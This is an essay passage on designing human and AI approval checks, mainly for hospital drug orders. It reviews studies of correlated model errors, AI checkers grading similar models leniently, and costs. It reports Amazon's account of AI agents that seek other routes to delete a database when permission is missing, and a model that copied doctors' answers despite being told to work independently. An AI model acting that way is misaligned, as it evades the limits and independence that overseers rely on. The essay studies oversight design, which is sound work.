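Some advocates of writing several versions of a program attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment had limits, since the programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience. But the result held up forty years later when AI coding agents did the programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents built on 23 models and tested the 48 programs that passed the entry test. More than one program failed on 429 of a million cases,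 compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to determine whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many did this by calculating the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. A few other failures came from a passage about angles that can be read in two ways. The specification was therefore a shared source of error here, although Knight and Leveson had thought that none of their students' shared faults came from unclear instructions.

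Changing the coding agent did not reliably produce different errors. In 87 of the 158 pairs where the two programs came from different agents and each had failed at least once, both failed on exactly the same cases. Even so, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed on an average of 131 cases, compared with 387 for single programs.

Experiments like these require many failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence when failures are extremely rare. A hospital would have the same difficulty with fatal errors that happen once every several years.

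### Which cancers each reader found alone

Kelly and colleagues' study is the companion to the NHS arbitration study and used the same AI system. It covered 115,973 women at five screening services and counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months. The original screening had found 876 of the 2,001 cancers. Another 336 appeared between screenings, and the next screening found 789. The study's published rates imply roughly this overlap between the first human reader and the AI system, before any arbitration:

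| | Cancers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both flagged | 770 | 39% |
| Only the first reader flagged | 100 | 5% |
| Only the AI system flagged | 310 | 15% |
| Neither flagged | 820 | 41% |

If their misses had been independent, the human and the AI would both have missed about 520 cancers. Even with the overlap, adding the AI system raised the share of cancers flagged from 44 to 59 per cent.

Kelly and colleagues also compared pairing the first reader with a second human and pairing the same reader with the AI system. The second human flagged 40 cancers that the first reader and the AI system both missed, while the AI system flagged 231 that both humans missed.

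Kelly and colleagues classed 35 of the 40 cancers (88 per cent) and 215 of the 231 (93 per cent) as high risk, meaning they were invasive or were fast-growing types still confined to the milk ducts. The researchers suggest that using AI shifts detection towards more dangerous cancers, but chance could easily explain a difference of five percentage points when one group has only 40 cancers.

A clinic would not have diagnosed all 231 earlier, because the arbitration study found that panels dismiss many correct AI flags. Some flags were also right only by luck. The AI system marked the tumour itself in 58 per cent of the interval cancers it flagged and in 53 per cent of the flagged cancers found at the next screening.

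Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, examined 1,254 cancers from a programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening had missed 305 of the cancers, and 252 received less than the AI system's top risk score. There were 183 cancers in both groups, three times the 61 expected if the two were independent.

In women with the least dense breasts, the two radiologists caught 93.5 per cent of cancers and the AI system caught 79.3 per cent. In women with the densest breasts, where normal tissue can hide a tumour, the radiologists caught 62.8 per cent and the AI system caught 80.9 per cent. The AI system had a laxer threshold, which helped it in this comparison. It gave its top score to 9 per cent of healthy women, whereas a first reader flagged 2.4 per cent. When the threshold was set to match the first reader's false alarms, the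 AI system and the first reader caught almost the same share of all cancers. But a laxer threshold can't explain why the AI system did worse than the radiologists in one group and better in the other. Density seems to have affected it much less than it affected them, so it would probably be most useful as a second reader for women with dense breasts.

### Would a second AI system help?

A hospital that adds another AI system from a different company may find that it shares some of the first system's blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, the models chose the same one 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Models from the same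 company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

These figures describe what happens once both models are wrong, but not how often that happens. A measure called *error consistency* covers this better. It starts with the share of questions on which two models are either both right or both wrong, and asks how far this exceeds chance:

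**error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If the actual figure is 91 per cent, their error consistency is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They are then both wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, instead of the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

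Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answers the models prefer and how strongly. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also found that models grading other models' answers gave higher marks to those that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. An AI checker may therefore be too lenient with a similar AI proposer.

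*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how much independent information nine models provide when they judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, the nine models are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Their majority vote did no better than the best single model, or only negligibly better. However, Kohli counted an answer as an error whenever it differed from the majority view of 100 people. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the errors may have been reasonable readings.

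Two-key checking requires both checkers to approve an answer, so its results can differ from those of a majority vote. On the Colombian legal questions, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. Yet all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6 per cent of the questions. If an answer needed every model's approval, few wrong answers would get through, but a single mistaken model could block a correct one.

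Under this rule, the most important measure is how often all the checkers approve the same wrong action, which depends on their accuracy as well as their correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used a version of the covariance formula to separate the two. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading it, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent. With another method, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families, but the share was higher, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent.

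Suppose two AI checkers each miss 20 per cent of wrong drug orders and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8 per cent of the wrong orders will get past both. If the hospital replaces one checker with an equally accurate system from another company and the correlation falls to 0.26, that share drops to 8.2 per cent. But if the new system misses 25 per cent by itself, the share is 9.5 per cent, and most of the benefit disappears.

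In each of these cases, the second AI system still catches at least half of the errors the first one misses. That could make a second system well worth having for a dangerous drug, although it would also add false blocks. It would not help the patient with the unrecorded allergy if both systems read the same notes.

A human may add more independence than a second AI system. Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But some of the variety among the annotators may have come from carelessness, and they were not experts doing high-stakes work.

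Direct comparisons with experts are scarce. In the simulated primary care consultations described earlier, doctors who could not see the AI system's wrong suggestion still made the same mistake 40 per cent of the time. That is a lot of overlap for a task with so many possible wrong answers, although the sample is small.

### When a team beats its better member

Many more experiments have measured how well people and AI systems perform together than how often both are wrong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on joint performance, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

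When people were better than the AI system, the two together beat either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the AI system alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI system 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system.

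Teams also did worse when choosing between fixed options, as a checker does when approving or refusing an action. They did better when creating something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could have been due to chance.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the newer experiments in the review, from 2022 and 2023, showed no overall loss or gain, which gave some reason for optimism. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, which looked at generative AI. Their October 2026 update covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever of the person or the AI system was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI system alone. Teams did better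 when the human and the AI system handled different parts of the task.

AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results for this update. Vaccaro and colleagues had an agent from a different model family audit samples of the work, but they warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

The losses may also have occurred because most experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI system was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the first review and found tentative evidence of better results in studies where participants were told how their decisions had turned out.

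These averages are a poor guide to two-key checking. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the first review, a person received the AI system's input and made the final decision alone. When someone wrongly overruled the AI system on a hotel review, the team got the answer wrong. Under two-key checking, the same disagreement would have gone to arbitration. These averages therefore mostly measure how well people choose between their own answer and the AI system's, and people can choose badly even when they and the system rarely make the same mistake.

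## How should such a check be designed, and when is it worth its cost?

The best-studied design choice is to require people to record their own answer before they see the AI system's. This helps mainly when the system is wrong. Whether a check is worth having depends mostly on how often the proposer makes mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do.

### Recording an answer first

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on diagnosing skin disease with an AI system's help, one with 623 members of the public and the other with 153 primary care doctors. When the system was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

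The doctors were generally good at resisting bad advice, even when a language model wrote a persuasive explanation for it, but members of the public were not. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that such explanations raised the public's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI system was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Even the doctors deferred strongly to explanations they saw before forming a view. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a possible remedy, which is to make users enter a diagnosis before the AI system suggests other conditions to consider.

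A trial with a more accurate system gave a different result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. Doctors who answered before consulting it scored 82 per cent on average, and those who consulted it first scored 85 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would most affect a patient, those who consulted it first did 8.9 per cent better (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

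The model alone scored about as well as either group, and the researchers had planted no errors in its advice, so doctors who began with its answer usually began with a good one. Recording their own answer first seems to have a small drawback in most cases and a benefit in the few where the AI system is wrong. That makes it more worthwhile for a drug that can kill than for a routine skin cream.

The AI also needs to form its answer without seeing the human's. In the group that answered first, doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it seems not to have done so. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, its output contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them. When it had not, its output matched another doctor's three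 diagnoses for the same case 3 per cent of the time.

To make an AI check independent, a hospital's software has to send the model the patient's record without the clinician's dose, save the model's answer and then compare the two figures. Telling the model to ignore the dose isn't enough. Withholding the dose takes none of the clinician's time, so hospitals have little reason not to do it wherever the answer is short enough to compare.

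Asking people to commit to an answer first does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research on *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting an AI system's answer. In one-off decisions, it has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in a 373-person experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing methods failed, particularly among participants who were less inclined to think hard. A busy clinician can also type any plausible number into the box just to move on.

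The same summary covers five studies, with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For drug orders, this suggests showing the latest kidney result beside the proposed dose, so the clinician can check the dose against it in seconds instead of searching the chart.

### Plans, risky actions and the question asked

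Developers reject an AI agent's plans much more often than its individual commands, which may mean that they read plans more carefully. The questions reviewers have to answer about a plan also seem to affect how often they miss errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. Those who had to consider the plan's assumptions missed errors least often, and those who got "what if" questions missed them most often. The difference was fairly small, and no other two groups differed reliably. Still, having to name the assumptions behind a 300-milligram dose gives a clinician a reason to consider the patient's kidney function.

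Approving a plan cannot replace approving the action, because a clinician might agree to treat an infection and never see that the order is for 2,000 milligrams. As one compromise, a person can approve the plan, fixed limits can apply to each step, and the software can request approval again only before an irreversible step.

Asking operators to approve only risky actions saves their attention, but how many errors they catch depends on how well the software picks those actions. Suppose a tired clinician reviews 10,000 drug orders, of which 200 are wrong, and catches 40 per cent of the errors, or 80. The hospital then sends the clinician only the 1,000 orders that the software rates riskiest. With more time for each order, the clinician catches 80 per cent of the errors among them. If those orders contain 150 of the errors, the clinician stops 120. If they contain only 90, the clinician stops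 72, and more wrong orders reach patients than before.

The AI system's confidence is a poor way to choose which orders clinicians check, since a confidently wrong proposal would skip the check. It is safer to choose by how dangerous the drug is and how hard its effects are to reverse. The hospital could also send clinicians a random sample of the orders the filter classed as safe, to find out what it misses.

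### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Software can also leave every case with the doctor and flag the ones that deserve suspicion. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They randomly assigned 72 doctors, all with some training in AI, to diagnose six written cases with or without warning cues. The doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on each case, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three.

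Doctors in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests. For each case, they also saw a numerical rating of its advice and a red, orange or green light, based on the average rating from three language models. The trial's registration lists these models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the model that supplied the advice also helped rate it. The light was red if the models' average confidence in the advice was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three were 100 per cent confident, and orange otherwise.

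The doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which is encouraging for a measure that takes almost none of the doctor's time. But the score combines cases with sound and flawed advice, so it does not show how many of the planted errors the doctors caught, or whether an orange light discouraged some of them from following good advice. It also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

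The planted errors probably made the raters' job easier, because the three models were judging mistakes they might never have made themselves. Models from different companies often share their natural mistakes, and a mistake that all three shared could get a high rating. The light would then reassure the doctor about wrong advice. A harder test would use ChatGPT's own errors and count how many turned the light red.

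### Testing checkers with planted errors

Planted errors test the checkers better than approval records, which don't show what share of errors the checkers catch. A hospital can measure that share by slipping known errors in among the real orders. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.

Measuring the catch rate precisely takes a fairly large number of planted errors. If a clinician catches 80 of 100, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87 per cent. To reliably detect a fall from 80 to 70 per cent, the hospital would need to plant about 290 errors before the change and 290 after it. That is feasible for a whole department but not for one clinician, so the method is better for testing the design of the check than for testing individuals.

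Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If a hospital had 20 real errors in 10,000 orders and planted 100 more, errors would be six times as common. Its clinicians would probably become more alert, like the specialists who read mammograms from a group in which half the women had cancer. The extra alertness may be welcome, but the measured catch rate would then hold only while the planting continued.

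To keep a planted order from reaching a patient, the software must cancel it even if the clinician approves it, as happened with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and no nurse should be able to see it before then. The planted errors should resemble those the AI system makes. Past errors that reached patients are the best source, because random typing mistakes would be too easy to catch.

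An AI checker is much easier to test than a human one. A hospital could run thousands of old errors and thousands of correct orders through it overnight to measure how often it catches errors and how often it blocks correct orders, and repeat the test after every software update.

### When nobody answers

A scheme also needs a rule for what to do when an approval doesn't come in time. The argument for such a rule rests on cases such as the delayed treatments in the warfarin trial rather than on experiments comparing time limits, so designers have to set the limit based on the task.

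For a patient with a serious infection, a hospital might give the pharmacist ten minutes to settle a dispute over the first dose, then let the clinician administer it and record why. A payment order should instead lapse if nobody approves it. In both cases, the AI system's proposal should not go ahead just because a person failed to respond, since the least attentive clinicians would then approve the most orders.

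The emergency route needs monitoring as well. If clinicians use it for one order in five, either the checker blocks too many correct orders or the route is too convenient. The route must also work when the AI system is down, because a software fault can block approval of orders for every patient in the hospital at once, while one keyholder's illness removes only one human checker.

### Two proposals

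*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas. It describes an assistant for the operators of a detector at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. One of CERN's large experiments cannot record data without this detector, and its operators have to diagnose faults quickly by combining alarms, logs and written procedures. At first, the assistant would only read this information and give advice.

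Later, the AI system could propose commands from a short list that experts had approved in advance, such as resetting certain circuit boards. It would give its reasons and show exactly what the command would do to the equipment, and the operator would have to confirm the command. Fixed rules would then check the command against the current state of the detector and block the command if, for example, the particle beam was in an unexpected condition.

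The AI system holds no key here because it never checks the operator. The rules check the operator instead. They have an advantage over a language model in this role because engineers can test them in advance and they don't use the assistant's persuasive explanation as an input. They also check the equipment after the operator has confirmed, so they can catch a change that happened while the operator was reading. But they can only catch dangers that someone has foreseen.

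Mermer and colleagues have not yet reported any tests. They plan to measure the assistant's accuracy by asking operators to mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. This would count a wrong suggestion as correct whenever the operator missed the error, so it would be better to have experts review a sample of the cases later.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, asks more of the approver in a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He imagines a future where AI systems outperform people at nearly every job and could run whole companies. Before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone, the AI system would have to get a person's approval and make sure the person understood the reasons, benefits and drawbacks. It might have to teach the person the background first, and even quiz them.

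Schulman calls his idea "deeply flawed". He expects strong pressure to drop it because it slows everything down, and he worries that regulators would extend it to protect jobs, as he says happened with conductors on the New York subway. He still thinks developers could start now by having AI assistants ask before they spend a user's money or hand over a password.

Approvers can click an ordinary button without reading the proposal. A quiz would make that harder, but if the proposer writes it, it will cover only what the proposer thought of. For example, an AI system that overlooked a patient's kidney function when proposing a dose would ask the clinician about body weight, and a clinician who answered every question correctly would approve the wrong dose. Someone else, or at least a different system with different information, should write the questions.

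Schulman would also have the AI system enforce the limit on itself. If the system wrongly judged an action to be minor, it would not ask anyone. The CERN design avoids this by putting the limits in separate software. A five-minute quiz on each of 10,000 drug orders would take 833 hours, so such a quiz suits only rare decisions with large consequences.

### What a check costs

Suppose each approval takes a clinician 30 seconds, and each refusal takes ten minutes of staff time to sort out. In the hospital where 200 of 10,000 orders are wrong, a clinician who catches 80 per cent of them and refuses 3 per cent of correct orders produces this bill:

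| | 200 wrong orders | 20 wrong orders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading all the orders | 83 hours | 83 hours |
| Sorting out refusals | 76 hours | 53 hours |
| Errors stopped | 160 | 16 |
| Staff time per error stopped | 1 hour | 8.5 hours |

An hour is little time to spend on stopping most drug errors. Eight and a half hours may still be reasonable for morphine, but hardly for vitamin tablets. Nurses face a similar trade-off, since a second nurse's check takes over six minutes whether or not there is an error.

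An AI checker takes almost no staff time to read the orders, so nearly all the staff time it uses comes from refusals. If it were as accurate as the clinician, it would use about 3.3 hours of staff time for each of the 16 errors it stopped. If it could cut its false blocks to 16 without missing more errors, the time per error stopped would fall to 20 minutes. Avoiding false blocks is therefore the most important way to limit the staff time an AI checker uses. These figures leave out the harm to patients who wait for a drug they need, which ended the warfarin trial.

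A check can also shift work from one person to another. Using AI as the second reader for mammograms halved ordinary reading but led to 50% more arbitrations, which take up the time of the most experienced staff.

People who work with AI may also lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using AI to find growths in the bowel in late 2021. In the three months before the change, the 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

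This result is worrying, but skill loss may not fully explain it. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, also a lower rate than before, which suggests that the workload or the patients had changed. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less watchful because they were used to the software pointing out growths.

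Either explanation would weaken the human check. A clinician who only reads AI-written doses could gradually get worse at spotting wrong ones, and the hospital might not notice until the AI system failed. Working out a dose before seeing the system's answer at least gives the clinician practice, which is another reason for independent checks on some orders.

### The case for removing the human key

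In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, argued that asking people to approve an AI agent's actions one after another is a poor safeguard. The technology news site The Next Web reports that he compared it to alarms in an emergency room. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones responds less reliably and eventually misses a real emergency. He said that people who approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

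Amazon relies more on limits that apply before anyone has to approve anything. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and the software narrows those permissions for each task. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs show which employee it acted for, and that employee remains responsible for what it does. Brandwine admits that none of this is foolproof. He describes agents that become fixated on deleting a database and look for another way when they lack permission. Explaining why the deletion would cause harm worked much better than just refusing.

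Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands supports Brandwine's point about fatigue. But his argument applies to long runs of small approvals, and Amazon itself introduced extra reviews by senior engineers after outages linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal page. An experienced colleague might well have known that the page was out of date.

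The economic case is clearest in breast screening. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, simulated 100,000 British women from their first invitation at age 50 until death. They compared today's practice of using two human readers with three alternatives, and measured health gains in *quality-adjusted life-years*, where one unit equals a year in full health.

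| Who reads the mammograms | Cost per woman, compared with two humans | Healthy years gained per 100,000 women | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two humans | – | – | 1,545 |
| One human and AI | £31 less | 19 | 1,506 |
| Two humans and AI | £73 more | 23 | 1,491 |
| AI only | £160 less | 9 | 1,535 |

Reading by AI alone was the most cost-effective option in every run of the model when each healthy year was valued at £20,000, a threshold that Britain's health service uses. Its effect on health is very uncertain, ranging from 77 healthy years lost to 94 gained per 100,000 women. But even a loss of 77 years would be valued at only about £1.5 million at that threshold, while the saving is about £16 million.

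In the model, keeping one human reader costs £12.8 million more per 100,000 women than using AI alone and prevents 29 deaths from breast cancer, or about £440,000 per death prevented. Preventing those deaths adds only about ten healthy years in total in the model, partly because it gives less weight to benefits far in the future, so the human reader isn't worth the cost by the health service's usual measure. Some people would still think it worth paying.

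Hill and Roadevin's accuracy figures for "AI only" screening include human decisions. The figures come from the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which the AI system could clear a woman by itself, but panels of specialists decided whether to recall the women it flagged. The model also assumes that the system's accuracy stays the same for decades. If a software update or a new type of X-ray machine made it less accurate, a clinic without human readers could miss cancers for months before the interval cancers revealed the problem.

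### The case for keeping it

People are most useful in cases unlike those the AI system has learned from. In the skin disease experiments, according to Zewe, the AI systems did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when the symptoms were atypical or the image contained something irrelevant. A hospital that removed the human check because the AI system was more accurate on average would lose the most accuracy in those unusual cases. It could limit human checks to those cases only if it could identify them without relying on the AI system's confidence.

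Accountability is a weaker reason to keep routine approvals than it first appears. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", in which a person takes the blame for a decision they had no real chance to judge. Under Amazon's approach, a named person is responsible without having to approve each step. But holding someone responsible afterwards doesn't prevent a wrong dose. When harm can't be reversed, it is still useful to have a person with the time and knowledge to refuse an action before it happens, rather than only a log of it.

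The law also limits how far companies can remove human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires them to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve every action, so a company could comply with monitoring and a stop button if the risks allowed.

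Article 14 also affects the AI key, because a block that nobody could lift would conflict with the requirement that people can override the system. A block that a pharmacist could lift but the prescriber could not would probably be acceptable, since the Act lets the organisation choose who oversees the system.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, and those areas cover many of the likely uses. The rule doesn't apply to checks that someone is who they claim to be, such as unlocking a phone with one's face.

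This arrangement gives humans two keys and the AI system none, and the humans see the system's proposal before they check it. They may also make the same mistake as the system. A face recognition system searches a large collection for the most similar face, so its wrong matches tend to be strangers who look very like the person in the image. Two people who each compare the same pair of photographs may both be fooled. Finding out where the stranger was at the time would be a better second check than comparing the faces again.

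Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply to biometric identification and other listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets people renew prescriptions through an AI chatbot made by the company Doctronic. The pilot is the clearest example of a plan to withdraw human approval in stages. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medicines and medical history, and looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor. The agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence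 Policy (2026), lasts 12 months.

In the first phase of Doctronic's prescription-renewal programme in Utah, doctors review every renewal. ABC News reported in July that they were still doing so and that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists, and none was a doctor. By October, the state also had pilots with other companies (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

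In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board warned that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Patients might still go unassessed if a doctor approves the chatbot's renewals without speaking to them.

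Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time. This agreement rate is a weak basis for removing the doctors. In 10,000 renewals, a 1 per cent mismatch would be 100 cases, and it matters a great deal whether the AI system or the doctor was right in them. The other 9,900 could include cases where both were wrong.

The review phase could supply better evidence if doctors decided on each renewal before seeing the chatbot's decision, and if someone followed up the patients. The phase would need to be large, because even if doctors found no serious error in 1,000 renewals, and missed none, the true error rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. Once the reviews end, doctors will see only the patients whom the chatbot refers to them. Utah would have to keep sending a random sample of the chatbot's renewals to a doctor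 to learn about the patients the chatbot wrongly considers safe.
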